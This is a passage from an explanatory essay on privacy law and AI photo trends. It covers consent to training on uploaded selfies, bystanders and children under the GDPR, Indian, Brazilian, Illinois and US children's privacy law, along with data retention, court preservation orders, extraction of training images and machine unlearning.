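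A default setting cannot meet this standard. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company whose online prize draw had a pre-ticked box allowing it to track visitors with cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, since nobody could tell whether the person had read the text beside it. OpenAI would face the same objection if it claimed that European users had consented to training by leaving the switch on.

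The GDPR is stricter about biometric data that a company uses to identify someone uniquely. The company needs explicit consent, meaning an express statement of agreement, unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. An app that only redraws Ana probably doesn't fall under this rule, so the company behind an ordinary photo trend needs just one of the GDPR's six general legal bases, which include consent.

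### Training without consent

Companies can instead rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that lets them use personal data for their own purposes if people's rights do not outweigh those purposes. OpenAI relies on it for training, according to its European privacy policy. Users don't have to agree, but they have a right to object.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered this practice at Ireland's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) confirms that consent does not rank above the other legal bases and that companies may be able to train on personal data without it. To do so, they have to pass a three-step test, which a regulator would apply to Ana's selfie roughly as follows.

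1. **Is there a legitimate interest?** The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, as opposed to speculative. The EDPB gives the example of developing a chatbot to assist users. Making an image model better at preserving likenesses would probably qualify too.
2. **Is the training necessary?** It is not if the company could achieve the same thing in a less intrusive way. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it has arrangements with stock photo vendors whose datasets include pictures of consenting models. The company would have to explain why those pictures are not enough. It could say that professional photos look different from the badly lit selfies people actually upload, which is a reasonable point, but it doesn't show how many selfies the company needs.
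3. **Do Ana's interests outweigh the company's?** This depends partly on what she could reasonably expect, given what the company told her, her relationship with it and the setting in which she shared the picture.

The third step could go either way. Ana deals with the company directly and could have read its policy, so she had a better chance of knowing about training than someone whose photo it scraped from a website. But she sent the selfie in a private chat to get a portrait, and many chatbot users don't know about training. The company can improve its case by protecting her beyond what the GDPR already requires. An opt-out that always works goes somewhat further than the law's right to object, which a company can sometimes override if it has compelling reasons.

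The Court of Justice has been sceptical of a similar argument. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, Meta said that combining Facebook users' data with information about what they did on other websites and apps helped it improve its product. The court accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights, because the practice was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. The case was not about AI, and collecting browsing history is more intrusive than training on one selfie, but a company still needs a better justification than wanting to improve its service.

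A German court was more sympathetic to Meta in 2025. On 23 May, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organization's request to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It also gave weight to the fact that users had been warned and could object or make their posts private. Two days earlier, Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, had decided not to block the plan after Meta improved its notices and objection form. In August, a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected another urgent application against Meta because it was filed too late to qualify as urgent.

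The Cologne ruling is encouraging for AI companies, but the court issued it in urgent proceedings after a quick review of the evidence. The ruling also concerned posts that search engines could already find, so it is a better precedent for training on the finished portraits people share publicly than on the selfies they upload to a chatbot.

A company that trains a model without a valid legal basis may still be allowed to use the model. According to the EDPB, the unlawful training should not make it unlawful to run the model if the company can show that the model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of anyone extracting a person's data from it is insignificant. The EDPB leaves other cases to national regulators, who can choose a response that fits the circumstances.

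### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to make it legally safer to train AI without consent. Its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the article would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems. People would have had a right to object, and their interests could still have outweighed the company's.

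Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* welcomes the idea. The German law firm considers consent barely workable for AI training and thinks the article would have reduced legal uncertainty. Its argument against consent is convincing for scraped data but weak for photo trends, where the company could ask for consent on the upload screen. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* is more critical. It points out that the right to object is largely theoretical once a company has trained a model on someone's data, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. A right to object is therefore much more useful to Ana before she uploads the selfie than after.

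The EU's member states rejected Article 88c in a compromise text dated 15 April 2026. The new article would have explicitly allowed companies to rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data for AI. Agence Europe (2026) notes that the member states went further than the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor, which had supported the article in February as long as it came with safeguards. Its headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, exaggerates the effect, because the member states left legitimate interests in the GDPR. Noerr reports that they moved the substance of the article to a recital, an explanatory passage with less legal force. A company that trains on selfies in Europe can therefore still make the argument Meta made in Cologne.

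The Commission also proposed that data should not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. This could greatly affect selfies in training sets. Under that definition, OpenAI might argue that pictures it cannot link to accounts, such as the 53 that its agents posted online, are no longer personal data in its hands, so the GDPR doesn't apply to them. A regulator could answer that a clear photo of a face always provides a means of identifying the person.

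Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) defends the Commission's approach. In June, the publication regretted that the member states had also dropped a plan to let a body other than the EDPB decide some questions about what counts as personal data. It had also supported an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in AI training, which could help a company whose training photos happen to show a user's headscarf or wheelchair. The member states' position isn't final, because the European Parliament must also agree to changes to the GDPR.

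### India and the data people volunteer

Huge numbers of Indians joined the trends of 2025 and 2026, but the country's new privacy law did not yet protect them. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government published the rules in November 2025. The provisions that set up a Data Protection Board took effect immediately, but the government gave companies until May 2027 to comply with the main duties, including those on notice and consent.

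Until then, companies follow rules from 2011 that require written consent for collecting biometric information. The rules define biometrics as technologies that measure features such as facial patterns "for authentication purposes", and making a retro portrait hardly fits that definition. The government said in 2011 that the rules apply to companies located in India, so they offer little protection against a company that processes photos in the United States. The new act will cover foreign companies that offer services to people in India.

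Consent under the new act must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a clear affirmative action. The act also limits consent to data that is necessary for the stated purpose. In the act's example, a telemedicine app asks a woman for consent to use her data for medical services and to read her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent counts only for the medical services, because they don't require her contacts.

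The same reasoning would apply if a portrait app presented training as part of making portraits. Ana's agreement would cover the portrait but not the training, which isn't necessary to make the portrait. The app could avoid the problem by presenting training as a separate purpose and asking her to consent to it too.

A company may not need consent for data that a person volunteers. The act lets it use the data for the purpose she provided it for, unless she indicates that she does not consent. For example, if a customer gives a pharmacy her phone number and asks for a receipt by text message, the pharmacy may use the number to send the receipt. An AI company could similarly use Ana's selfie to draw her portrait without a consent screen.

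The pharmacy example counts against any argument that Ana volunteered her selfie for every purpose in the company's privacy policy, including training, and never objected. A customer who gives her number to get a receipt has not volunteered it for a marketing campaign. India's act also has no general equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests", so without this argument a company would probably need consent for training. On paper, the act is therefore stricter than the GDPR about training on selfies, although nobody has tested this yet.

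The act's protection is much weaker once someone takes the last step of a trend and shares the result. The act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and it gives social media posts as an example. If Ana posts her 1980s portrait on a public Instagram account, any company could copy and train on it without breaking this law. The selfie in her chat would still be protected, even though both pictures show the same face.

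The act will also affect photos that people uploaded before it took effect. A company that already has someone's consent must send them a notice as soon as reasonably practicable, and may keep using the data until they withdraw consent. Someone in Delhi who joined the 1980s trend could therefore receive a notice about their selfie in 2027. But this provision applies only if the person consented, which a company would have trouble showing if all it had done was leave a training switch on.

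### Does a reward make consent less free?

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has considered whether people can freely consent to an iris scan when a company pays them for it. The case concerned World, a project developed by Tools for Humanity, which was co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. World scans people's irises with a metal sphere to confirm that each user is a unique human. In Brazil, it gave people who agreed to a scan cryptocurrency worth a few hundred reais.

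In January 2025, the ANPD ordered the company to stop offering cryptocurrency or any other payment for scans, and later rejected the company's appeal. Brazilian law requires consent to be free, informed and unambiguous, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as biometrics. The ANPD thought money could interfere with people's free choice, especially if they were poor. It was also concerned that people could not undo the collection if they changed their minds.

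It is reasonable to be more careful about paying people in need when they are giving up something permanently. Adults also accept unpleasant or risky work because they need money, but they can quit a job later, and nobody can replace their irises. The ANPD's decision can still seem patronizing because it took away an option that some people wanted.

A portrait is also a kind of reward, but it pressures people much less than cash does, and ChatGPT and Gemini users get it even if they refuse to let their data be used for training. World, by contrast, paid people specifically for the scan, and those who refused got nothing.

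The ANPD's reasoning would matter if a company offered something extra for allowing training, such as more free images each day or a cheaper subscription. Most people could turn down a few more images without hardship, but a subscription that someone relies on for work or study would be harder to give up. A large discount might also persuade people with little money to share photos that wealthier users would keep private.

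The ANPD has been more lenient about training where no payment was involved. In July 2024, it suspended Meta's plan to train AI on Brazilian users' posts, partly because the company had explained the plan poorly and made it hard to object. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and simplify the opt-out, and did not require Meta to get their consent first.

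## Who consents for the other people in the photo, and for children?

A person who uploads a group photo can consent only for themselves and perhaps for their own young child. AI companies leave it to the uploader to ask the others for consent, and the main American children's privacy law doesn't apply when an adult uploads a child's picture.

Suppose Ana joins the 1980s trend with a family photo instead of a selfie. It shows her, her husband Luis, their eight-year-old daughter Sofia and their friend Maya. Only Ana has accepted the company's terms for this upload, and Maya doesn't know that Ana uploaded the photo.

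### Who has to agree

In Illinois, the answer depends first on whether the software scans faces. If it makes a template of each face, the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires written notice to each person or their "legally authorized representative", and a release from one or the other. Ana can sign for herself and presumably for Sofia, but Luis and Maya have to sign for themselves. BIPA doesn't define a legally authorized representative, so the company might argue that Luis authorized Ana when he told her to go ahead. But he was probably approving a funny picture, not a face scan he didn't know about. Maya doesn't need an account to be protected, because the appeal judges in *Zellmer v. Meta*, a case brought by a non-user, accepted that BIPA also covers people who aren't customers. If the software doesn't scan faces, BIPA doesn't require anyone's consent, including Ana's.

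Under the GDPR, the photo is personal data about all four people. Ana is probably exempt because the regulation doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, but the company is not. If the company relies on consent for training, it needs consent from all four. Maya can't have given it, since consent requires an affirmative act and she hasn't done anything.

OpenAI relies on legitimate interests instead, so it would have to weigh Maya's interests as well as Ana's. Maya's case is stronger because she didn't choose the service or see any notice about training. She has a right to object, but she can't use it against an upload she doesn't know about. The GDPR also gives particular weight to children's interests, which makes training on Sofia's face harder to justify.

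In British Columbia and Alberta, the company probably couldn't infer Maya's consent, because she neither volunteered her information nor received a notice that she could decline. The two provincial regulators reasoned this way about scraped web data in the joint report on OpenAI, published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Quebec generally requires a company to get a person's consent when it collects information about them from somebody else. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian must consent. Ana could therefore consent for Sofia, but if Maya uploaded the picture, she could not.

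Canada's federal office is more flexible and accepts that OpenAI may rely on implied consent to train future models on scraped text, even though other people may have posted some of it without the person's knowledge. That view is based largely on OpenAI's filter for identifiers in text, so it doesn't easily extend to a photo of Maya's face. The Canadian offices also treat young people's information as sensitive, which normally requires express consent.

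### What the uploader promises

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Ana promises that she has "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed" to upload the photo. The *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same promise. The *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are stricter about pictures and forbid users to reproduce anyone's likeness without "express consent and all necessary rights". Read literally, these terms bar Ana from making the portrait without first asking Luis and Maya.

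Lawyers call a promise like this a warranty, a statement that one party to a contract guarantees to the other. If Ana's promise is false, she has broken her contract with OpenAI, which can suspend her account. But Maya is not a party to that contract, and Ana can't consent for Maya by claiming to have her permission.

The warranty may still help the company in court. If Maya sued under BIPA, the company could argue that it wasn't reckless because it had relied on Ana's word. If that argument succeeded, the maximum award would be lower. Ana probably wouldn't have to reimburse the company, because the indemnity in OpenAI's terms, a promise to cover the company's costs when someone else sues it, applies only to businesses and organizations.

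Suppose Ana does ask, and Maya says yes. Maya has most likely agreed only to a retro portrait, and the rule on likenesses doesn't require Ana to mention training. OpenAI's position is rather awkward because it tells Ana to get Maya's express consent for a single picture, but may train on Maya's face without Maya's express consent if Ana leaves a default setting alone.

Only Ana can change the training setting for her chats. Maya may have turned training off in her own ChatGPT account, but that doesn't cover photos of her that a friend uploads. She also can't delete the photo from Ana's account.

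If Maya has never accepted OpenAI's terms, the company would have more trouble using its arbitration clause to keep her claim out of court than it would with Ana's.

### Asking someone the company cannot identify

The companies have a good practical argument for leaving it to the uploader to get consent. Ana can message Maya, but OpenAI receives a picture of four people, usually without their names. To ask Maya, it would first have to find out who she is, perhaps by making a template of her face and searching for a match. Many people would find that more intrusive than training on the photo. The GDPR doesn't require companies to collect extra information to identify someone if their only reason is to comply with the regulation.

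OpenAI made a similar argument in Canada about scraped text. It said it could not practicably notify everyone mentioned in its training data, that it was reasonable to assume people had lawfully published what they posted about others, and that the law already offered remedies when they had not. A defender could also point out that for decades people took group photos to a shop to be developed, and nobody expected the shop to get written consent from everyone in them.

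The regulators rejected OpenAI's assumption. Three of the offices said it was unreasonable to assume that people had known about and agreed to everything others posted about them. Quebec's regulator said OpenAI should look at the context and, if in doubt, not collect the information. Ana's warranty gives the company somewhat better grounds for its assumption than a public web page does, but few users read the terms, so the company has reason to doubt that Ana asked anyone. The comparison with a photo shop supports only part of the companies' case. The shop developed the pictures and gave them back, which is like making the portrait, but training is a further use the customer did not request.

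Critics can also reply that a company doesn't need to identify Maya to leave her out of training. Software can count the faces in a picture without working out whose they are, so the company could exclude every picture with more than one. It would lose useful examples of group portraits and still fail to exclude a photo of Maya alone that Ana had uploaded. In Illinois, a cautious company might worry about whether locating faces counts as scanning their geometry. Still, the difficulty of asking bystanders is a reason to use fewer of their pictures rather than assume they agree.

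Friends may find it fairly easy to agree. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which participants negotiating their privacy preferences agreed in 97.5% of scenarios, taking just over three minutes. A reminder before the upload, like the warnings tested in *Imago Obscura*, might prompt Ana to start that conversation, but it would do little for strangers in the background of a beach photo. Kyi and colleagues argue that individual consent is often impractical for bystanders and propose that representative groups decide on their behalf, an idea they have not yet tested.

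### Children who upload their own photos

The main American law on collecting children's personal information online is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, sets out the details in a rule that it amended in 2025. The rule applies to online services directed to children under 13, and to other services that actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. These services must notify a parent and get the parent's verifiable consent before they collect, use or disclose the information.

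"Verifiable" means the company must take steps to check that the person agreeing is a parent. According to Inside Privacy's *Federal Trade Commission Updates, Streamlines COPPA FAQs*, one accepted method uses face recognition to check a parent's photo ID, so a check meant to protect a child's facial data may involve scanning the parent's face.

The U.S. children's online privacy rule covers an ordinary photo of a child, as the National Law Review explains, so parents don't have to prove that software measured the face. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended it to add biometric identifiers that "can be used for" automated or semi-automated recognition. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* lists facial templates and faceprints among them. Because the definition depends on what the data can be used for, a company could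 not avoid it just by promising not to recognize anyone. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026, more than four months before the 1980s trend, to comply with nearly all of them.

In its commentary on the COPPA Rule amendments, the FTC also said that disclosing a child's information to third parties to train AI is "not integral" to a service and would require consent, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). A children's portrait app would therefore need a parent's consent before giving selfies to another company for training.

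The general rule requires parental consent before a company uses a child's information, so it covers an app maker that trains its own model, even though the FTC's statement does not. It is less clear whether a parent could refuse this training and still let the child have the portrait. The rule forbids companies to require more information than an activity reasonably needs, but training can reuse the same selfie without collecting anything more.

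ChatGPT is a general service, and OpenAI's terms require users to be at least 13, or older where a country sets a higher age. Users under 18 need a parent's permission, though OpenAI doesn't explain in its terms how it checks this. The FTC does not treat a general service as directed to children just because some children use it, so for most photo trends the question is whether the company actually knows that a particular user is under 13.

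| Who uploads the photo | Service | Does the COPPA rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-year-old | Portrait app aimed mainly at children | Yes |
| A ten-year-old who gives their real age | App directed partly to children | Yes |
| A ten-year-old who claims to be 20 | General chatbot | Only if the company actually knows the user is under 13 |
| A 15-year-old | General chatbot | No |
| A parent | General chatbot | No |
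| A parent | Part of an app aimed mainly at children | Probably, because the company must treat every visitor there as a child |

It can be hard to establish whether OpenAI knows that a user is under 13. The company collects a date of birth when someone creates an account and may also estimate the user's age. If its software estimates that a user is probably under 13, a regulator could argue that OpenAI now knows this, and the company could reply that an estimate of probability doesn't count as knowledge. A selfie that shows a child's face doesn't prove that the user is a child, since adults upload pictures of children too.

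A test based on actual knowledge arguably gives companies a reason not to look closely at age. But a stricter test could push them to check everyone's age, which might mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults who only want a portrait.

Small portrait apps may find it harder to argue that they aren't directed to children. The FTC's guidance gives a dress-up game as an example of a child-oriented activity. An app that turns users into princesses or cartoon heroes could look similar, although the FTC considers the whole service and its audience before deciding.

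### Parents who upload their child's photo

COPPA does not protect Sofia when Ana uploads her picture. An archived 2004 version of the Federal Trade Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the law covers information collected from children, not information about them from parents or other adults. Later guidance applies this to photos uploaded by a parent or grandparent, and the FTC repeated in 2025 that the rule covers information collected from children. So neither the new biometric definition nor the FTC's view on AI training helps Sofia, even if the software makes a template of her face.

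The law relies on parents to protect their children from companies, but in a photo trend, a parent is often the one who gives the company the picture. Parents make far more serious decisions for their children, such as those about schools and medical treatment, so it would be absurd to make Ana prove her authority before she could have a family portrait. But she hasn't made a decision about training unless she knows about it. A grandparent or friend has no general authority to decide for Sofia, and COPPA doesn't cover their uploads either.

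BIPA fills part of this gap by protecting people of any age, whoever uploads the picture, but it applies only if software scans the face. COPPA covers a photo even without a scan, but only when the child supplies it. If Maya uploads a picture of Sofia to a general chatbot that doesn't scan faces, neither law requires anyone to ask Sofia's parents.

OpenAI's privacy policy has a similar gap. OpenAI asks people to report cases in which a child under 13 "has provided" personal data, and promises to investigate and, if appropriate, delete the data. Sofia hasn't provided any data, so this part of the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to deleting her picture, though it might still do so if Luis asked.

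Regulators have so far said more about children's information in text than in pictures. The Canadian investigation found that OpenAI had not screened out websites aimed at children when it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the training data included information about children. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI made one commitment specifically about children, which was to test, by early November 2026, a safeguard that makes its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives. The safeguard would help very few children, and it limits what the models reveal, not which pictures OpenAI trains on. The lawsuit that two fathers and their children brought against Meta in September 2026 could test the issue more directly, because it concerns the use of family photos to train image models.

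## Can a face be withdrawn once it has been stored or trained on?

People who regret joining a photo trend can usually delete the stored photo, and some laws require companies to destroy face templates even if nobody asks. It is harder to get a copy deleted once a company has set it aside for training. After a model has trained on a selfie, the only sure way to remove the selfie's influence is to train a new model without it.

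### How long a company may keep a face

The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15*, the part of BIPA that deals with retention, requires a company that possesses biometric identifiers to publish a retention schedule. The company must destroy each identifier once it has satisfied the "initial purpose" for collecting it, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It must also follow its own schedule unless a court issues a warrant or subpoena. If a portrait app's schedule promises deletion within 24 hours, keeping a template for a week breaks the law.

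In *Mora v. J&M Plating*, an Illinois appeal court held that a company's duty to write a retention and destruction schedule begins when it first possesses biometric data, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois appeals court holds that BIPA section 15(a) requires retention and destruction* (2022). The trial judge had ruled for the employer because BIPA sets no time limit for producing a schedule. Under the appeal court's ruling, a portrait app that scans faces needs a schedule before users start uploading selfies.

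Texas's CUBI requires companies to destroy a biometric identifier within a reasonable time, and no later than a year after the purpose for collecting it expires, regardless of when the person last used the service. The exemption for AI development probably removes even this deadline for a portrait app that never identifies anyone.

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, though the law sets no fixed period. This rule covers both the selfie and any template. People also have a right to erasure when the company no longer needs the data, when they withdraw the consent it relied on, or when they object to processing based on its legitimate interests and it has no overriding reason to continue. The company normally has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complicated.

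### One selfie, uploaded once

Suppose Ana uploads a selfie to the portrait app with a face encoder on 10 September 2026, gets her portrait a minute later and never opens the app again. The table shows when the company would have to destroy her face template if she lived under each law.

| | The app collected the scan only for the portrait | The app also listed "improving our models" as a purpose |
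|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 10 September 2026, once it has made the portrait | 10 September 2029 at the latest |
| Texas, without the AI exemption | 10 September 2027 at the latest | A year after the company stops improving its models with it |
| Texas, with the AI exemption | No deadline | No deadline |
| GDPR | When the app no longer needs it, probably the same day | No fixed date, but Ana can object and the company must justify keeping it |

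These dates apply only to the template, because neither Illinois's nor Texas's biometric law sets a deadline for deleting the selfie. If Ana had used Gemini with its default settings, Google would delete her saved chat after 18 months, on 10 March 2028. ChatGPT would keep a saved chat until she deleted it.

The second column shows how a company benefits from naming improvement as a purpose. A model can always be improved, so the company can argue that the purpose is never fulfilled. In Texas, the one-year period might then never begin. Illinois's three-year rule limits this problem, but mainly for people who stop using the service. Someone who uploads one selfie to a chatbot and then asks it for recipes every day arguably has a new "interaction" with the company each time, which restarts the three years.

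Ana could answer that BIPA refers to the initial purpose, so a company that collected her scan for a portrait can't postpone the deadline by deciding later to train on it. The act also requires the company to tell her beforehand how long it will use the scan, and a term such as "until our models stop improving" hardly specifies that. Under the GDPR, a regulator could ask why the company still needs her selfie after it has finished training its model.

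Engineers may need to keep some training data after that to find out why a model draws dark skin badly, or whether it has memorized somebody's picture. That justifies keeping a dataset for a while under restricted access, as Canada's federal regulator accepted. It is a weaker reason for refusing to remove one selfie when its owner asks, since losing one picture would hardly affect the engineers' work.

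### When a court forbids deletion

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve "output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and Wang wanted to know whether the chats users deleted contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Her order covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws required it to erase, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. Days later she declined to narrow it.

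According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected everyone with a Free, Plus, Pro or Team account, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. Someone who had joined the Ghibli craze and deleted the chat on 20 April could have expected it to be gone by 20 May, but the order came a week before then. It is unclear whether OpenAI also had to save uploaded selfies, though a finished portrait is more obviously an "output".

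OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue saving output from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named. The company said in October that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data, which dated from April to September 2025.

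The publishers have obtained other chats since. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, and that OpenAI eventually gave them controlled access to 20 million after removing or masking personal information. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million output logs. The publishers have also accused OpenAI of deleting too much. In July they asked for sanctions over missing logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

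OpenAI called the original demand an overreach that broke its promises to users. The objection was reasonable, since the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit and nobody asked them. But a court can't decide a case on evidence that is deleted after 30 days, and privacy laws allow data to be kept for legal proceedings. BIPA has an exception for warrants and subpoenas, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that a company needs for legal claims. A biometric lawsuit could have the same effect as the copyright case. If Ana sued a company over her selfie, it would have to preserve the selfie as evidence, and in a class action it might have to preserve everyone else's.

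### Finding one photo among billions

If Ana asked OpenAI to delete the training copy of her selfie, the company might reply, as it did about the 53 images its agents posted, that it can't tell whose picture is whose. Under the GDPR, if the company can show that this is true, the right to erasure doesn't apply unless she supplies information that lets the company find the data.

Ana could supply the selfie, and the company could hash the file and look for matching copies, as it already does with known abuse images. This wouldn't require a template of her face. The search would fail if she had lost the original, or if the company had cropped or altered its copy too heavily for the hash to match. It also wouldn't find the family photo that Maya uploaded. To find every picture of Ana, the company would have to search its whole collection with a template of her face.

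Outsiders don't know how well OpenAI can search its training data. In the copyright case, the company said it had no way to do so. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian report, the publishers say an OpenAI engineer testified in April 2026 that the company had already run such searches for news articles. They also allege that OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymized chats before they sued. These are one side's allegations, and an article is much easier to search for than a face, but they are still a good reason to ask for proof when a company says it can't find something.

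### What a trained model remembers

The best-known test of whether image models store pictures appears in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They studied Stable Diffusion, an openly available model trained on 160 million images. The researchers took the 350,000 images that appeared most often in its training data, used their captions as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in all. If many of the 500 were almost identical, the model had probably memorized a training image.

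The model produced near-copies of 94 of the 350,000 images by a strict measure of similarity, or about one in 3,700. Most of the extracted images were photos of a recognizable person, and most had appeared in the training data at least 100 times. This is fairly reassuring for someone who uploads a selfie once. But Google's larger Imagen model did worse, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images and three of 500 unusual ones that had appeared only once.

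Some newer models are easier to extract pictures from. An autoregressive image model builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes a sentence, and OpenAI described the generator behind the Ghibli craze as one of these. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave such models the first part of a training image and let them complete it. They recovered 698 training images from one model with only 5,000 attempts, but 36 from a second and five from a third. These results show that a model's design greatly affects how much can be extracted, but they are weak evidence about ChatGPT, because an attacker would already need part of the photo and the models tested were research models trained on a public collection of pictures.

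The same researchers built a test that detects whether a model was trained on a particular picture. On the models that leaked the most training data, it identified about 95% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of others. They present this as an attack on privacy, but Ana could use such a test to find out whether a company had trained on her selfie. She would need access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't normally give to users.

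A model can also retain a person's likeness without storing any single photo. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) prompted four image models to draw 1,269 public figures by name and compared the results with real photos. The more famous the person, the closer the likeness tended to be. For the least famous tenth, the test could hardly distinguish real names from invented ones, which suggests the models were making up a plausible face. Most people who join a trend are less famous than anyone on that list, and OpenAI tries to remove names before training, so a stranger who typed Ana's name would be unlikely to get her face.

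A model may still retain something of an ordinary person. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly regard memorization as a built-in property of large models rather than a fault in training. In language models, the passages at greater risk include rare or unique ones as well as duplicated ones. Future methods might also extract selfies that current methods can't.

Some avatar apps copy an image model and train the copy further on ten or twenty selfies of one customer. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to recover the training photos from models of this kind that people have shared online. These personal models memorize more because they are trained on so few pictures, but they are also much easier to withdraw. The company can delete one customer's copy without affecting anyone else.

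### Can a model forget a face?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is nothing like deleting a row from a database, because a selfie has no location in the model. The standard solution is to remove the selfie from the training data and retrain from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. A company could process thousands of requests together, but it would still have to retrain again as new ones came in.

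Bogen and colleagues stress that lawyers are still debating whether the GDPR's right to erasure covers trained models as well as stored data. Many computer scientists assume that it does. The European Data Protection Board says a model can be anonymous in some circumstances, which suggests that the answer will vary from model to model.

Methods that require less computation adjust the existing model, and they can leave much of the information about a person behind. *RULER* (2026) reports an experiment on a small model that had learned to classify people by gender from 4,324 photos of 158 people. The model had also learned information about their identities, though nobody had trained it to. On a scale where 0.5 means no detectable trace, it scored 0.94 for the smallest group of people the researchers wanted it to forget. Two common unlearning methods left most of that trace in place. The researchers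 ran each test only five times, too few for statistical significance, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has forgotten someone merely because it no longer produces their picture.

Making a model forget one person can also damage its images of others. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) report in *I-CARE* that making an image model forget George W. Bush also worsened its pictures of Tony Blair, though its pictures of Arnold Schwarzenegger still looked like him. The model linked Bush's face to his name, which gave engineers something to target, but they would have no such name to target for Ana.

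Another approach changes the model's output without changing the model itself. In *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, Tok (2026) added a small component to Arc2Face, a research model that draws people from face templates. The component alters the template of the person to be forgotten so that the model draws somebody else. Tok tested this on 30 people with very close lookalikes. Redirecting each person to the nearest lookalike worked completely for only nine, and face recognition software still recognized the original person in about half of the new pictures. Redirecting to a less similar person worked for all 30.

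Tok calls this redirection because the model itself is unchanged. The method also needs templates of the person to be forgotten. Ana would have to let the company scan her face to stop the model from drawing her, and in Illinois the company would need her written release for the scan.

Ana probably wouldn't want this anyway. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing what the model produces. A portrait tool whose model was never trained on Ana's photos can still redraw her when someone uploads one. Removing her old selfie wouldn't stop a stranger from doing that, and blocking every picture of her would also stop her from joining the next trend.

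Companies could plan for withdrawal before they train a model. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a design in which a company trains several smaller models on separate portions of the data and averages their results. To withdraw a photo, the company drops the model that was trained on it. But the company has to know which portion contains the photo, and it may not know if it has cut the link between photos and accounts. Most users can realistically expect only that their photos will be left out of the next model. Companies replace their models often, so the wait may not be long. This works only if the company deletes the training copy of the photo and doesn't build the new model from the old one.

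### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data, a remedy called model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. The best-known case involving faces concerned Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos. The FTC (2021) alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition for most users, who couldn't turn it off, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, the company used the photos to develop face recognition technology, which it offered to government and other customers.

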